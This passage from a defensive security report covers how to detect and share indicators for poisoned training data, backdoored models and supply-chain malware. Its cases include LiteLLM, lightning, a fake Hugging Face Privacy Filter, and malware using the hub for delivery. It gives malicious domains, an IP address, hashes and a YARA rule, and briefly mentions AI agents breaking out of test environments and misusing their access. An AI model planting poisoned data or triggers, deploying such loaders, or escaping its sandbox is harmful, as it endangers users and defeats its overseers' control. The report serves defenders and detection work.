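| Hash of a confirmed poisoned record | Yes | No | Almost none |
| Mismatch with the hash recorded at collection | Only if the content changed after collection | Same condition | Resized images, corrected pages |
| Domain registered after collection | Only if the attacker took over the domain | Same condition | Lapsed or sold domains |
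| Unusual phrase in many records | Yes, if there are enough copies | If they keep the phrase | New products, website footers |
| Labels changed from a trusted copy | If the copy contains the original records | Same condition | Corrections, new labelling rules |
| Cluster of near-duplicates | Yes | Lightly edited ones only | Reprinted news, standard legal text |

### How good a filter needs to be

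To protect a model, a developer can remove suspicious records without proving that anyone planted them. Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents directly into the training data, so their figure of 250 counts only documents that get past any filter. If a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker needs to plant about 2,500 to get 250 through. If it removes 99%, the attacker needs to plant about 25,000, which are easier to notice.

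A weaker filter could still stop an attacker who planted only 250 documents. Since 100 documents were too few in these experiments, catching 150 of the 250, or 60%, would have been enough. The same detection rate wouldn't stop an attacker who planted 1,000, because 400 would remain.

A filter's published detection rate applies to the attack its makers tested. A filter that removes unpredictable text should catch most of the gibberish documents, but it would probably miss the poisoned examples for Llama, which were harmful questions with fluent answers. A fair test would include several kinds of poison, with reworded versions of each, at a realistic concentration. Testing on a half-poisoned set gives little information about false alarms in a dataset that is 0.0025% poisoned.

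Suppose a filter catches 225 of the 250 poisoned records and also removes 1% of the clean ones. It deletes about 100,000 harmless records out of 10 million, a loss most developers of large models could easily accept. But only one deleted record in 445 is poisoned, so a deletion is not a good reason to accuse the record's author or block its source. Uneven removal can also damage the model. A filter based on perplexity may remove much more than 1% of poetry, computer code, dialects and languages that were rare in its own model's training data, because these are all hard to predict.

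For this reason, a filter's output should stay inside the company until someone has examined it. If an investigator finds that 225 of the deleted records share a phrase, and that the text always changes in the same way after it, others can use that finding. The company can then publish the hashes, the source domains with their collection dates, and a description of the change. The phrase may be a working trigger, so it needs the same caution as one recovered from a model.

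## Indicators in packages, containers, accounts and network traffic

Teams that work with models also install Python packages and container images, and attackers can steal from them through this software without touching a model or dataset. Version numbers, hashes and domain names work better here than on weights, because users don't alter packages the way they quantise or fine-tune weights. These indicators still fail, mainly when attackers publish under a real project's name or deliver files through the model hub itself.

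### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. It has more than 95 million downloads a month, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages.

The attack started with a different tool, Trivy, which scans software for known security flaws and which many projects run automatically whenever they build a release. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes how attackers with stolen credentials released a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags on its GitHub Action (a ready-made build step) to malicious commits. A tag is a movable name for a commit, so a project that requested an old, trusted version by its tag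 received the new code without changing anything. The code then searched the build machine's memory and files for credentials.

StepSecurity found that LiteLLM's security-scanning script ran Trivy, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names Trivy as the probable source of the attackers' access. On 24 March the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release pipeline.

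In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program used LiteLLM's proxy module. Version 1.82.8 added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python executes certain lines in `.pth` files every time it starts, so running any Python program on a machine with this version triggered the code. The code collected passwords, cloud credentials and Kubernetes tokens, encrypted them and sent them to `models.litellm[.]cloud`, a domain that LiteLLM doesn't own. (Analysts add the brackets to prevent accidental clicks.) It also installed a background service that repeatedly checked a second domain, `checkmarx[.]zone`, for more code to run.

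| Sign | Where to look | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 | Lists of installed packages, build logs | Machines that somebody has since upgraded, unless a log survives |
| `litellm_init.pth` | Python's package folder | Version 1.82.7 |
| `~/.config/sysmon/sysmon.py` and `sysmon.service` | The machine's disk | Machines that no longer exist |
| Requests to either domain | DNS and network logs | Networks that keep no logs |
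| Pods (groups of containers) named `node-setup-*` | Kubernetes audit logs | Machines outside Kubernetes |

Build machines often disappear when the job ends, so logs may be the only evidence. LiteLLM published scripts that search old GitHub and GitLab job logs for the two version numbers. By default, they cover only the current day, from 08:00 to 12:44 UTC. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, or until about 13:11. Anyone using the scripts should set the date to 24 March and extend the window to 16:00, the time LiteLLM gives in its advice to users.

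PyPI recorded over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It estimated from LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute that 40–50% of installations did not specify a version and so got the newest one. Projects that specified an older version were safe. A lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package a project uses, gives the same protection and also detects replaced files.

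Checking hashes would not have helped without a recorded hash to compare against. Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* reports that the attackers rebuilt the package with valid hashes, so the files matched their own listing. The reliable check was to compare the package with its source code, because the malicious lines never appeared in LiteLLM's GitHub repository. LiteLLM later compared its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the corresponding commits and found them all clean.

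### Releases that skip the usual build

Another machine-learning package, `lightning`, shows how much a defender can learn from the way somebody built a release. On 30 April 2026 attackers published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, which stole credentials as soon as a program imported the package. Costa, in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, compared them with the last genuine release:

| Feature | 2.6.1, genuine | 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, malicious |
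|---|---|---|
| Matching release and build run on GitHub | Yes | No |
| Version of setuptools, the packaging tool | 80.10.2 | 82.0.1 |
| Python version used for the upload | 3.9.25 | 3.14.3 |
| Sister packages `pytorch-lightning` and `lightning-fabric` | Published within five seconds | Not published |
| Signed statement of origin | None | None |

Any one of these differences could be innocent, since developers upgrade Python and sometimes release one package by hand. All four together are much harder to explain. Anyone can check most of them, but the Python version comes from upload records that Costa's company, Safety, collects.

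The signed statement in the last row is called an attestation. PyPI can accept uploads through Trusted Publishing, in which a build service proves its identity and receives a short-lived credential, so there is no permanent token to steal. An attestation then ties the file to a particular commit and build run. PyPI suggests giving more scrutiny to releases made outside a project's usual workflow. A missing attestation would have been a useful warning for `torchmetrics`, a related package whose latest release had one, but not for `lightning`, whose genuine releases had none.

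A project's publishing method also changes when it recovers from an attack. LiteLLM and Telnyx, a telephony package that the same attackers compromised three days after LiteLLM, both adopted Trusted Publishing afterwards. Lightning AI replaced all its release credentials, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026). A defender who blocked every such change would therefore have blocked the repaired versions too. It is simpler to wait briefly before installing new releases. PyPI recommends setting package installers to ignore anything published in the last few days, and it quarantined all three packages within hours. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a scanner that lets those through.

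### Container digests and layers

A container image is a stack of layers, each an archive of the files that one build step added or changed. Every layer has a SHA-256 digest. A file called the manifest lists the layers, and the manifest's hash is the image's digest. People usually request an image by a tag such as `0.69.4` or `latest`, which the publisher can move to a different image at any time.

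Trivy's release system sent the malicious build to Docker Hub and to registries run by GitHub and Amazon. Datadog's list identifies the bad images by name and tag, which is enough for searching deployment records. A digest would be more precise, because it also finds renamed copies in a company's own registry. Layer digests can also find images that a company built on a malicious one, since these have different image digests but normally share the malicious layers. However, rebuilding a layer usually changes its digest even when the files are the same, because the archive records when each file was last modified.

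LiteLLM's official image was unaffected because its build specified exact package versions. A company that ran `pip install litellm` in its own build that day could have installed version 1.82.8. Deleting the package in a later build step would remove it from the finished container, but its files would stay in the earlier layer, where an investigator could find them. Any Python command that ran between the installation and the deletion would have started the malware, so the credentials available to the build may have leaked even if the finished image looks clean.

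LiteLLM has signed its container images since version 1.83.0 and recommends fetching the public key by commit hash instead of by tag. The Trivy attack supports this advice, because the attackers moved many tags.

### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a downloadable model that finds and removes personal information in text. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes an imitation that the company found on 7 May. The imitation's model card, the description on its page, was almost identical to OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's PDF. Unlike OpenAI's, it told users to download the repository and run `start.bat` or `loader.py`.

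Hubs could search for copied model cards, but many honest people who convert a model also copy its card. As with chat templates, the lines that differ from the original are more informative. An added instruction to run a script, for example, is a good reason to read the script.

`loader.py` began with fake model-training code. A function whose name suggested that it verified checksums then fetched a command from JSON Keeper, a public site for sharing snippets of data, and ran it in a hidden PowerShell window. On Linux and macOS this step failed without an error message. The attacker could edit the command at any time without changing the repository (The Hacker News, 2026), so pinning the repository to one commit would have kept the loader the same but not the command it downloaded.

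The command recorded by HiddenLayer downloaded a batch file from `api.eth-fastscan[.]org`. The file set Microsoft Defender to ignore the malware, then started a program that stole browser passwords, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets and sent them to `recargapopular[.]com`. To start the program with full privileges, the file created a scheduled task whose name imitated Microsoft Edge's updater, and deleted the task two seconds later. The task would not have appeared in the machine's scheduled tasks the next day, but a log of newly created tasks might still include it.

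HiddenLayer noticed that some accounts that had liked the fake model also followed `anthfu`, an account that had uploaded six repositories on 24 April, named after models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their `loader.py` had a different hash from the one in the fake Privacy Filter, but it fetched its command from the same JSON Keeper address. Blocking either loader's hash would have missed the other loader, while the address matched all seven repositories. If anyone had reported one of the six earlier, Hugging Face could have found the fake Privacy Filter by scanning new uploads for that address. The scanner would have had to decode the address first, because the loader stored it in encoded form.

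### Why popularity and account age are weak evidence

The fake model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes both numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the model, 504 were named with a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 with an adjective, a noun and four digits. One such name is not evidence of a fake account, but even if half of all real users had names like these, 657 out of 667 would be practically impossible by chance. HiddenLayer published no comparison with a legitimate model.

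Download records can also contain signs that the counts were inflated. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals abused GitHub, YouTube and VirusTotal to push crypto-stealing malware* (2026) describes malicious trading and gambling tools with over 44,000 downloads on the software site SourceForge. About 37,460 of the downloads seemed to come from Android devices, although the tools ran only on Windows and macOS. Model hubs could look for similar mismatches in their own records, which outsiders usually can't see.

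Real popularity doesn't make a package safe either, since LiteLLM and `lightning` both had millions of genuine downloads before the attacks.

Attackers also use fake or stolen accounts to hide warnings. A GitHub report of the LiteLLM compromise drew more than 196 comments, most of them automated messages such as "Worked like a charm". According to Proulx (2026), the attackers also used a maintainer's account to silence the disclosure. The account `pl-ghost` closed a warning about `lightning` within about a minute. A security report that a maintainer closes at once without explanation, or that fills up with thanks from strangers, needs checking through another channel.

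Blocking very new accounts would stop some attackers, but not those who take over an established account, as LiteLLM suspects happened to one of its maintainers on PyPI. A hub can also look at what accounts publish. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026), attackers used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (small hosted web apps) and 1,559 GitHub repositories to advertise fake game cheats. Thousands of pages about game cheats on a site for AI models would be suspicious however old the accounts were.

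Names are also poor identifiers. Hugging Face addresses a model by the author's name and the model's name, as Unit 42 explains, and authors can change their names. The ARTEX attacker changed names within five hours but kept the same account ID. Published indicators should therefore include the account ID wherever the hub shows it.

### When malware uses the hub for delivery and storage

A company can block a malicious domain with little disruption if its staff have no other reason to visit it. An AI company can't block Hugging Face so easily, and several groups of attackers have taken advantage of this.

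Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, analysed one such case for JFrog. The package `js-logger-pack`, on the JavaScript registry npm, looked like an ordinary logging tool. When someone installed it, a script downloaded a program from the Hugging Face repository `Lordplay/system-releases` and left it running in the background. The program recorded keystrokes and could search the disk for passwords. When the operator asked for a folder, the program compressed it and uploaded it to a private Hugging Face dataset, using an access token the operator supplied.

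Traffic to Hugging Face is encrypted, so unless a company decrypts it or sends it through its own proxy, its network logs would show the domain but not the repository. The company couldn't tell this upload from a researcher saving a dataset. The program also contacted one other machine directly, at `195.201.194.107`, to receive commands. That address is a good indicator while the attacker keeps using it, but an earlier version of the package used a different server.

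The programs for Windows, Linux and two kinds of Mac had different hashes, but all four contained the same malicious JavaScript. One hash of that script therefore covers every version, provided that the scanner can unpack the programs. A similarity digest of the whole file would probably also match harmless programs packaged the same way, because the rest of each program is an unmodified copy of Node.js, the standard software for running JavaScript.

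The Hugging Face account gave better clues. Its six older repositories were for sports and computer-vision models, and their commits consistently carried one author's identity. On 19 April a new repository appeared, containing programs instead of models, and its commits soon switched to the name and email address of an executive at an unrelated company. Git lets anyone enter any author name, and Satou concludes that the attacker was impersonating the executive. The name therefore doesn't help identify the attacker, but the sudden change of identity and content is still a useful sign that someone has taken over an account or begun to misuse it. A new colleague could also cause a change of identity.

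Bitdefender's *Android Trojan Campaign Uses Hugging Face Hosting for RAT Payload Delivery* describes another campaign that evaded hash-based detection. Victims installed a fake security app called TrustBastion, which asked for an update. The app contacted `trustbastion[.]com`, which returned a link to a Hugging Face dataset containing the real malware, a program that could watch the phone's screen and steal banking passwords. The attackers published a slightly different copy about every 15 minutes, so if analysts took a day to find one and share its hash, about 96 more would be out by then.

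The dataset received more than 6,000 commits in about 29 days, an average of about one every seven minutes. Some copies therefore probably took more than one commit, or the pace varied. Few legitimate datasets consist of an Android app that changes every few minutes, and Hugging Face could detect that pattern without recognising any of the copies.

The four hashes Bitdefender lists from this first wave belong to the fake security app, which presumably changed less often than the malware it fetched. Bitdefender also lists the internal package name `rgp.lergld.vhrthg`, but the settings of one app it examined contain `rgpp.lerlgl.vhrthg`. An exact search for the first name would miss the second, whether the attackers varied it or somebody mistyped it. Bitdefender relies more on behaviour, such as an app asking for screen recording, permission to draw over other apps, and Android's accessibility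 controls. Legitimate accessibility tools may ask for some of these, so the full combination is better evidence than any one request.

Even when malware uses its own server, the server's address can be short-lived. Help Net Security's *AI developers targeted via trojanized GitHub repositories* (2026) describes cloned repositories of popular AI tools whose malware looks up its server's address on the Polygon blockchain. When defenders block the address, the attackers change one blockchain entry to direct every infected machine to a new server.

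### Signs that lasted

Several of these attackers struck more than once, so it is possible to see which signs outlasted the first attack:

| Attacks | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, then Telnyx | Package, server, method of hiding the code | The public key that encrypted the stolen data |
| `anthfu`, then the fake Privacy Filter | Account, repository names, hash of the loader | The address that supplied the command |
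| `js-logger-pack`, then `terminal-logger-utils` | Package name | The name `MicrosoftSystem64` on infected Windows machines |
| TrustBastion, then a second app called Premium Club | App name, dataset, server, hashes | The underlying code |

VPN Central's *Hackers used Hugging Face to deliver second-stage malware* reports the third pair, but says only that the later package appears to continue the same tactic. The attackers could have changed nearly everything in the last column within minutes. They may have kept these details because replacing a key or a folder name brings no benefit until defenders start searching for it. Publication gives attackers a reason to change such signs, so they can soon lose their value.

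Behaviour on the machine should remain a useful indicator for longer than a program's name. The operator of `js-logger-pack` can rename `MicrosoftSystem64`, but a logging package that downloads a program, sets it to start with the computer and uploads folders to Hugging Face will look suspicious under any name. A company whose researchers need to upload to Hugging Face can't block all uploads to it, but it can record which program makes each one and investigate any that didn't come from the usual tools.

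## Recording and sharing indicators

Security firms often publish the indicators for a malicious model in a report written for people, as ReversingLabs did with the nullifAI hashes. An analyst can copy a hash from a report into a search tool, but a company that follows hundreds of reports needs records that its software can load directly. These records are usually in STIX format, and organisations often exchange them through TAXII, a protocol for requesting new records from another organisation's server. STIX has standard fields for the hash of a malicious model, but the sender and recipient must agree on extra fields to share tensor hashes, trigger tests or lists of poisoned records this way.

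### One malicious model as a STIX record

OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) describes STIX as a graph in which relationship objects connect other objects. Some of these hold an analyst's conclusions, such as an indicator, a piece of malware or a campaign, and others hold observed facts, such as a file or a network address.

The table shows an indicator for one of the two files from `glockr1/ballr7`, with the SHA-1 hash that ReversingLabs published. The identifier, the writing date and the confidence score are made up for the example.

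| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | `indicator` | Kind of object |
| `spec_version` | `2.1` | Version of STIX |
| `id` | `indicator--6d0f2c1e-5b7a-4c39-9e84-1a2b7f30c5d8` | Lets other objects refer to this one |
| `created` and `modified` | `2025-02-10T09:00:00.000Z` | When the author wrote and last changed the record |
| `name` | `nullifAI model file from glockr1/ballr7` | Label for human readers |
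| `indicator_types` | `malicious-activity` | What a match suggests |
| `pattern` | `[file:hashes.'SHA-1' = '1733506c584dd6801accf7f58dc92a4a1285db1f']` | What to search for |
| `pattern_type` | `stix` | Language of the pattern |
| `valid_from` | `2025-01-20T00:00:00Z` | Start of the indicator's validity, here the day ReversingLabs reported the model |
| `confidence` | `95` | The author's confidence, from 0 to 100 |

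The pattern matches any file with that hash, regardless of its name. A defender should also search downloads from before the `valid_from` date, because the file was already malicious when somebody uploaded it. The date is more useful for a campaign like Mir2k's, where it can record when each version of a model file appeared.

The indicator gives a scanner the file's hash, and a malware object records why the file is dangerous. In this example, the malware object has the name `nullifAI reverse shell` and the type `backdoor`. Its `is_family` field is `false` because it describes one sample, not a family. A relationship object of type `indicates` links the indicator to the malware object. The attacker's IP address belongs in a second indicator, with the pattern `[ipv4-addr:value = '107.173.7.141']`, linked to the same malware object. With separate indicators, an analyst can retire the address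 when the attacker abandons the server and keep using the hash.

In STIX's list of malware types, `backdoor` means a program that gives an attacker remote control of a machine, such as a reverse shell. If an analyst used this label for a Llama model that writes insecure code after a trigger, recipients would look for network connections that don't exist. STIX allows values outside the list, so the analyst could enter a new one such as `model-backdoor` instead.

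Recipients who find a match can send back a sighting, an object that points to the indicator and records when, where and how often they saw it. If KIberblick had shared its discovery of the timdedid file on Ollama as a sighting, subscribers' software could have prompted them to check models from Ollama as well.

### Model details without a standard field

STIX 2.1 defines objects for files, software, user accounts and malware, but none for models or datasets. Its file object has standard extensions for archives, PDFs, images, Windows programs and files on NTFS, the Windows file system.

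Some AI indicators fit existing STIX objects. A file object can list the files inside it, including one appended to the end, as Mir2k did with the ollie program. The user account object has separate fields for an account's ID and its login name, so a record of the ARTEX campaign could keep both. STIX also has standard names for ssdeep and TLSH digests, but its pattern language can only test whether two digests are equal, so a recipient needs other software to apply a similarity threshold.

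Several other details have only a poor substitute:

| Detail | Closest standard field | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor hashes | The file object's `hashes` | Meant for hashes of the whole file |
| Trigger test | Free text in `description` | Software can't run it |
| Base model | A `variant-of` link between two malware objects | Labels an innocent base model as malware |
| Repository commit | A link in `external_references` | Most tools will treat it as a footnote |
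| Poisoned training records | An `artifact` object, STIX's term for a block of bytes | No field for which parts of the record the hash covers, or how to treat spaces |

If an analyst recorded a malicious fine-tune of Llama as a variant of Llama, a recipient who blocks everything in the malware list would block the legitimate base model too.

### Adding the missing fields

Anyone can add fields or whole objects to STIX through an extension definition. Each definition has its own identifier, and an object that uses the extension stores the new data under that identifier. OASIS's *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025), a draft, calls for documentation, examples and a JSON schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted fields. Authors can submit the definition to a shared GitHub repository, publish it elsewhere or keep it within a private group.

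The standard extension for Windows programs lists a program's sections, each with a name, a size and its own hashes. An extension for models could list tensors in the same way, and a defender could search it with a pattern such as `[file:extensions.'extension-definition--…'.tensors[*].sha256 = '…']`. The hashes take up about 1.3 kB of text if the record lists only the 20 tensors that an attacker changed, as in the earlier example, and about 19 kB if it lists all 300. Either is small enough to send, but antivirus software normally hashes whole files, so the recipient also needs a program that computes tensor hashes.

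A trigger test needs a new object with fields for the trigger, the expected response and the number of trials. Existing threat-intelligence software could store and forward this object, but only a program that loads the model and runs the prompts could carry out the test. The model's hashes should therefore go in an ordinary indicator linked to the new object, so that recipients who cannot run the test can still find the file.

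One drawback of extensions is that recipients are free to ignore them. The draft policy also requires the validator to accept extension data by default when it doesn't have the schema, so a truncated tensor hash or a misspelt field name could pass unnoticed. Competing extensions can coexist, even as candidates for the official standard. Two security firms could publish the same tensor hashes in different fields, and a tool that reads one firm's field would miss the other's hashes. The quickest way to avoid this would probably be for a large hub to pick one definition and use it for all its own findings.

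*CTI4AI* (Nguyen, Morgan and Mittal, 2022) was an early attempt to adapt STIX to AI. Its prototype attacks a model, records the weakness it finds as a modified STIX object, and shares that object through a TAXII-type server. *CTI4AI* adds five objects to STIX, for the type of attack, the attacker's method, the kinds of user affected, how the model is hosted, and what it is used for.

Nguyen and colleagues give one example, a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Small changes to the test images cut its accuracy from 90.74% to 44.41%. The description in the resulting record names the attack, the dataset and the architecture, but no particular file, and it omits both accuracy figures. It would apply equally to thousands of models that students have trained on the same data. The record also gives the attacker's motive as personal gain, although the attack took place in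 the researchers' own test. In this report's terms, the record describes a vulnerability, and it contains nothing a defender could search for. They called the system a work in progress and said the format needed further development.

MITRE releases ATLAS techniques as STIX attack patterns, so an analyst can link the nullifAI malware to the technique of compromising an AI supply chain. MISP, an open-source platform that many organisations use to exchange indicators, offers ATLAS techniques as labels and has a template for recording chatbot prompts. The labels help analysts group related attacks, but they don't identify malicious files.

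### What a YARA rule adds to a hash

A YARA rule describes features that a file must have to match, so one rule can cover many files with different hashes. JFrog and Düzgün both published such rules. The example below, which is not one of JFrog's, uses marker strings and a file name from the ARTEX campaign:

```
rule artex_test_markers
{
    meta:
        description = "Marker strings from the ARTEX models"
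    strings:
        $a = "RCE43861"
        $b = "NOEXFIL"
        $c = "modeling_evil"
    condition:
        filesize < 1MB and any of them
}
```

The `meta` part is for human readers. The `strings` part lists text or byte sequences, and the `condition` combines them with other tests. If the attacker changed a comment in the Python file, the file's hash would no longer match, but this rule still would. The rule would also match a text file that contains a copy of JFrog's report. Its size limit keeps the scanner from searching the weights, but also makes the rule miss the same strings inside a large pickle.

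Conditions can also specify where a string appears. A rule for poisoned templates could require the letters GGUF at the start of a file and the word "powershell" within the first 20 MB, where the metadata usually is. This rule would probably catch the timdedid template, but it would also flag a harmless template written for a Windows coding assistant. A match is therefore only a reason to read the template.

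YARA searches bytes as they are stored, and compression normally hides the strings inside a file. A scanner therefore has to unpack archives such as the nullifAI files, which were in 7z format, before it applies a rule. Checking where a GGUF file should end is easier in an ordinary program such as gguf-radar than in YARA, because the scanner must first work through a table whose entries vary in length. A backdoor in the weights contains no text to search for.

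A STIX indicator can carry a YARA rule in its `pattern` field, with `pattern_type` set to `yara`. A group that already exchanges STIX records can therefore share YARA rules without a separate system.

### Public databases and scan results

Defenders who don't belong to a sharing group can still consult several public sources, though few of them hold indicators for models:

| Source | What an entry holds | Who can read it | Use in finding a malicious model |
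|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner results on Hugging Face, including Protect AI's and JFrog's | A verdict on each file, often with a reason | Anyone who opens the repository's page | Good before downloading, less useful once the hub has removed the repository |
| Protect AI's Insights DB | Findings for each scanned version of a model | Anyone | Good for checking a named model |
| VirusTotal | Verdicts from many antivirus engines, filed by hash | Anyone can look up a hash, but downloading samples requires a subscription | Good for renamed copies of a known file |
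| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques and case studies | Anyone | Explains an attack but rarely identifies a file |
| AVID | Weaknesses and failures of AI systems | Anyone | Limited, since most entries describe flaws |
| AI Incident Database | Harm that AI systems have caused | Anyone | Very little |
| OpenSSF's malicious-packages list | Registry, package name and affected versions | Anyone, including by bulk download | Good for the software around a model |

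The OpenSSF list is the easiest for software to use. Its entries follow the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format, which many dependency scanners already read, so a build can fail automatically when it requests a listed version. This works because a package name and version on PyPI identify one release. A comparable list of models would need commits and file hashes, because the files under a model's name on a hub can change.

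The scan results cover far more models but need more careful interpretation. Protect AI reported in April 2025 that it had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models had its own repository, 3.7% of the repositories would be affected. Düzgün scanned more than 3 million repositories for one kind of attack and found five malicious ones. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 145,000. Most of the 352,000 issues are therefore probably risk flags, such as a pickle that imports an unusual function. A company that imported them all as indicators would mostly investigate harmless models.

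### Organisations that share AI threat information

In its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asks AI developers and users to report attacks and weaknesses voluntarily and suggests what details to include. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Members of similar centres for banking, health care and other industries already exchange indicators. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the job jointly to Homeland Security, the White House's cyber director and the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards.

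*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a paper from the IT industry's centre, IT-ISAC, argues instead for using the existing industry centres. The argument has some merit, because a malicious PyTorch file reaches a bank through the same download tools as any other malware, and the bank's security team already reads its industry's threat feed. But model hubs and developers hold much of the evidence about malicious models, and a bank-only group would have little contact with them.

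Progress on the new centre has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). The White House has since set up an AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reports that public discussion of the task force had left CISA out, and that experts thought this could hamper its work with companies that run critical infrastructure.

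Industry groups have also proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented it on 4 August as a draft for public comment, with contributions from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and others. SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations and look for recurring causes. The proposal cites NASA's confidential aviation reporting system as a precedent. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have to meet deadlines, such as notifying customers within 72 hours. The Open Secure AI Alliance, the group behind the proposal, lists SAFE as a current request for comments in *AI security has to be built in the open* on its website.

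SAFE could also publish detection rules and reusable tests, which might help with malicious models. Much of the discussion has concerned agents that get out of control. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that such failures often have "no signature to match". This is a fair point about agents that misuse their access, but others can check a poisoned GGUF file's hash, template and length. Reports of near misses would be valuable in both cases. The nullifAI models, for example, exposed a gap in PickleScan even though they may never have infected anyone.

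The US standards agency NIST is working on guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on 2 November about a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) A presentation at the workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguished information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuous exchange in several directions, while incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority. Indicators belong mainly to information sharing, because a hash is most useful to other defenders within hours, before anyone has established the full facts for a regulator.

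Participants asked for common formats for documenting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov, and NIST may update its guide to sharing threat information, SP 800-150. NIST also plans to study what technical evidence AI reports should include, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The plan has no deadlines, so security firms and hubs will probably settle on their own formats first.

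### Whether the law protects sharing

A company that shares indicators may worry about lawsuits, regulators and competition law. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. It lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another and the government, and protects them from liability when they follow its rules. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that the Act also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules.

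As of 5 December 2026, the Act is in force until 11 December. Its original term ended in September 2025, and Congress has extended it since, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

The House has passed a renewal until 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep it. The same section would define AI in law and require the government to maintain the ability to share indicators in real time. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). On 3 December, Senate majority leader John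 Thune took the first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that he expected the text that weekend at the earliest. Government funding also runs out on 11 December, so Congress has a strong reason to pass something by then, but the defence bill could still drop out of the package.

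If the Act lapses again, companies could still publish a hash on a blog, but they would have more reason to hesitate before sending a customer's network logs to a competitor.

The Act's definition of a cyber threat indicator should cover most indicators for malicious models. It includes information needed to identify malicious code's control servers or a method of defeating a security control, so it clearly covers the server address in the nullifAI files. It is less clear that it covers a list of training records that teach a model to flatter one politician, since the law was written with attacks on computer systems in mind. The Act also requires companies to remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat. Someone who shares poisoned web pages would have to check them for names and addresses first, which is another reason to share hashes instead.

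Other recent US programs don't fill the gap. The Department of Homeland Security has set up a council called ANCHOR-CI where companies and officials can discuss threats, but its charter omits the liability protection that participants had under its predecessor, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI. Gold Eagle could handle a bug in a model-loading library, but a malicious model doesn't fit because its publisher won't patch it.

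### Confidential details

Even with legal protection, companies have commercial reasons to stay silent. CNA reports that AI companies took weeks or months to disclose several cases of agents breaking out of their test environments, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found the breakouts. A company that discovers a backdoor in its own product has similar reasons to delay.

Participants in the NIST workshop saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the private information in them. For example, the logs that prove someone used a trigger may also contain a patient's medical questions.

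STIX has handling labels that limit how information may be shared. They follow the Traffic Light Protocol, in which red means that only the named recipients may see the information and the least restrictive label allows publication. An author can label a whole object or a single field. For a backdoored model, the file's hashes could be public while the trigger is labeled red. The label doesn't encrypt anything, so the sender has to delete the trigger from the public copy. Storing the trigger in a separate object makes it less likely to be published by accident.

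Customers who reach a model through another company's API depend on that company to keep evidence of a compromise and to warn them about it. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants recommended contract terms on incident notification, audit rights and the preservation of evidence. A customer could ask the provider to record which checkpoint answered each request. If the provider later learns that a checkpoint was backdoored, it can work out which customers received answers from that checkpoint.

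### False submissions

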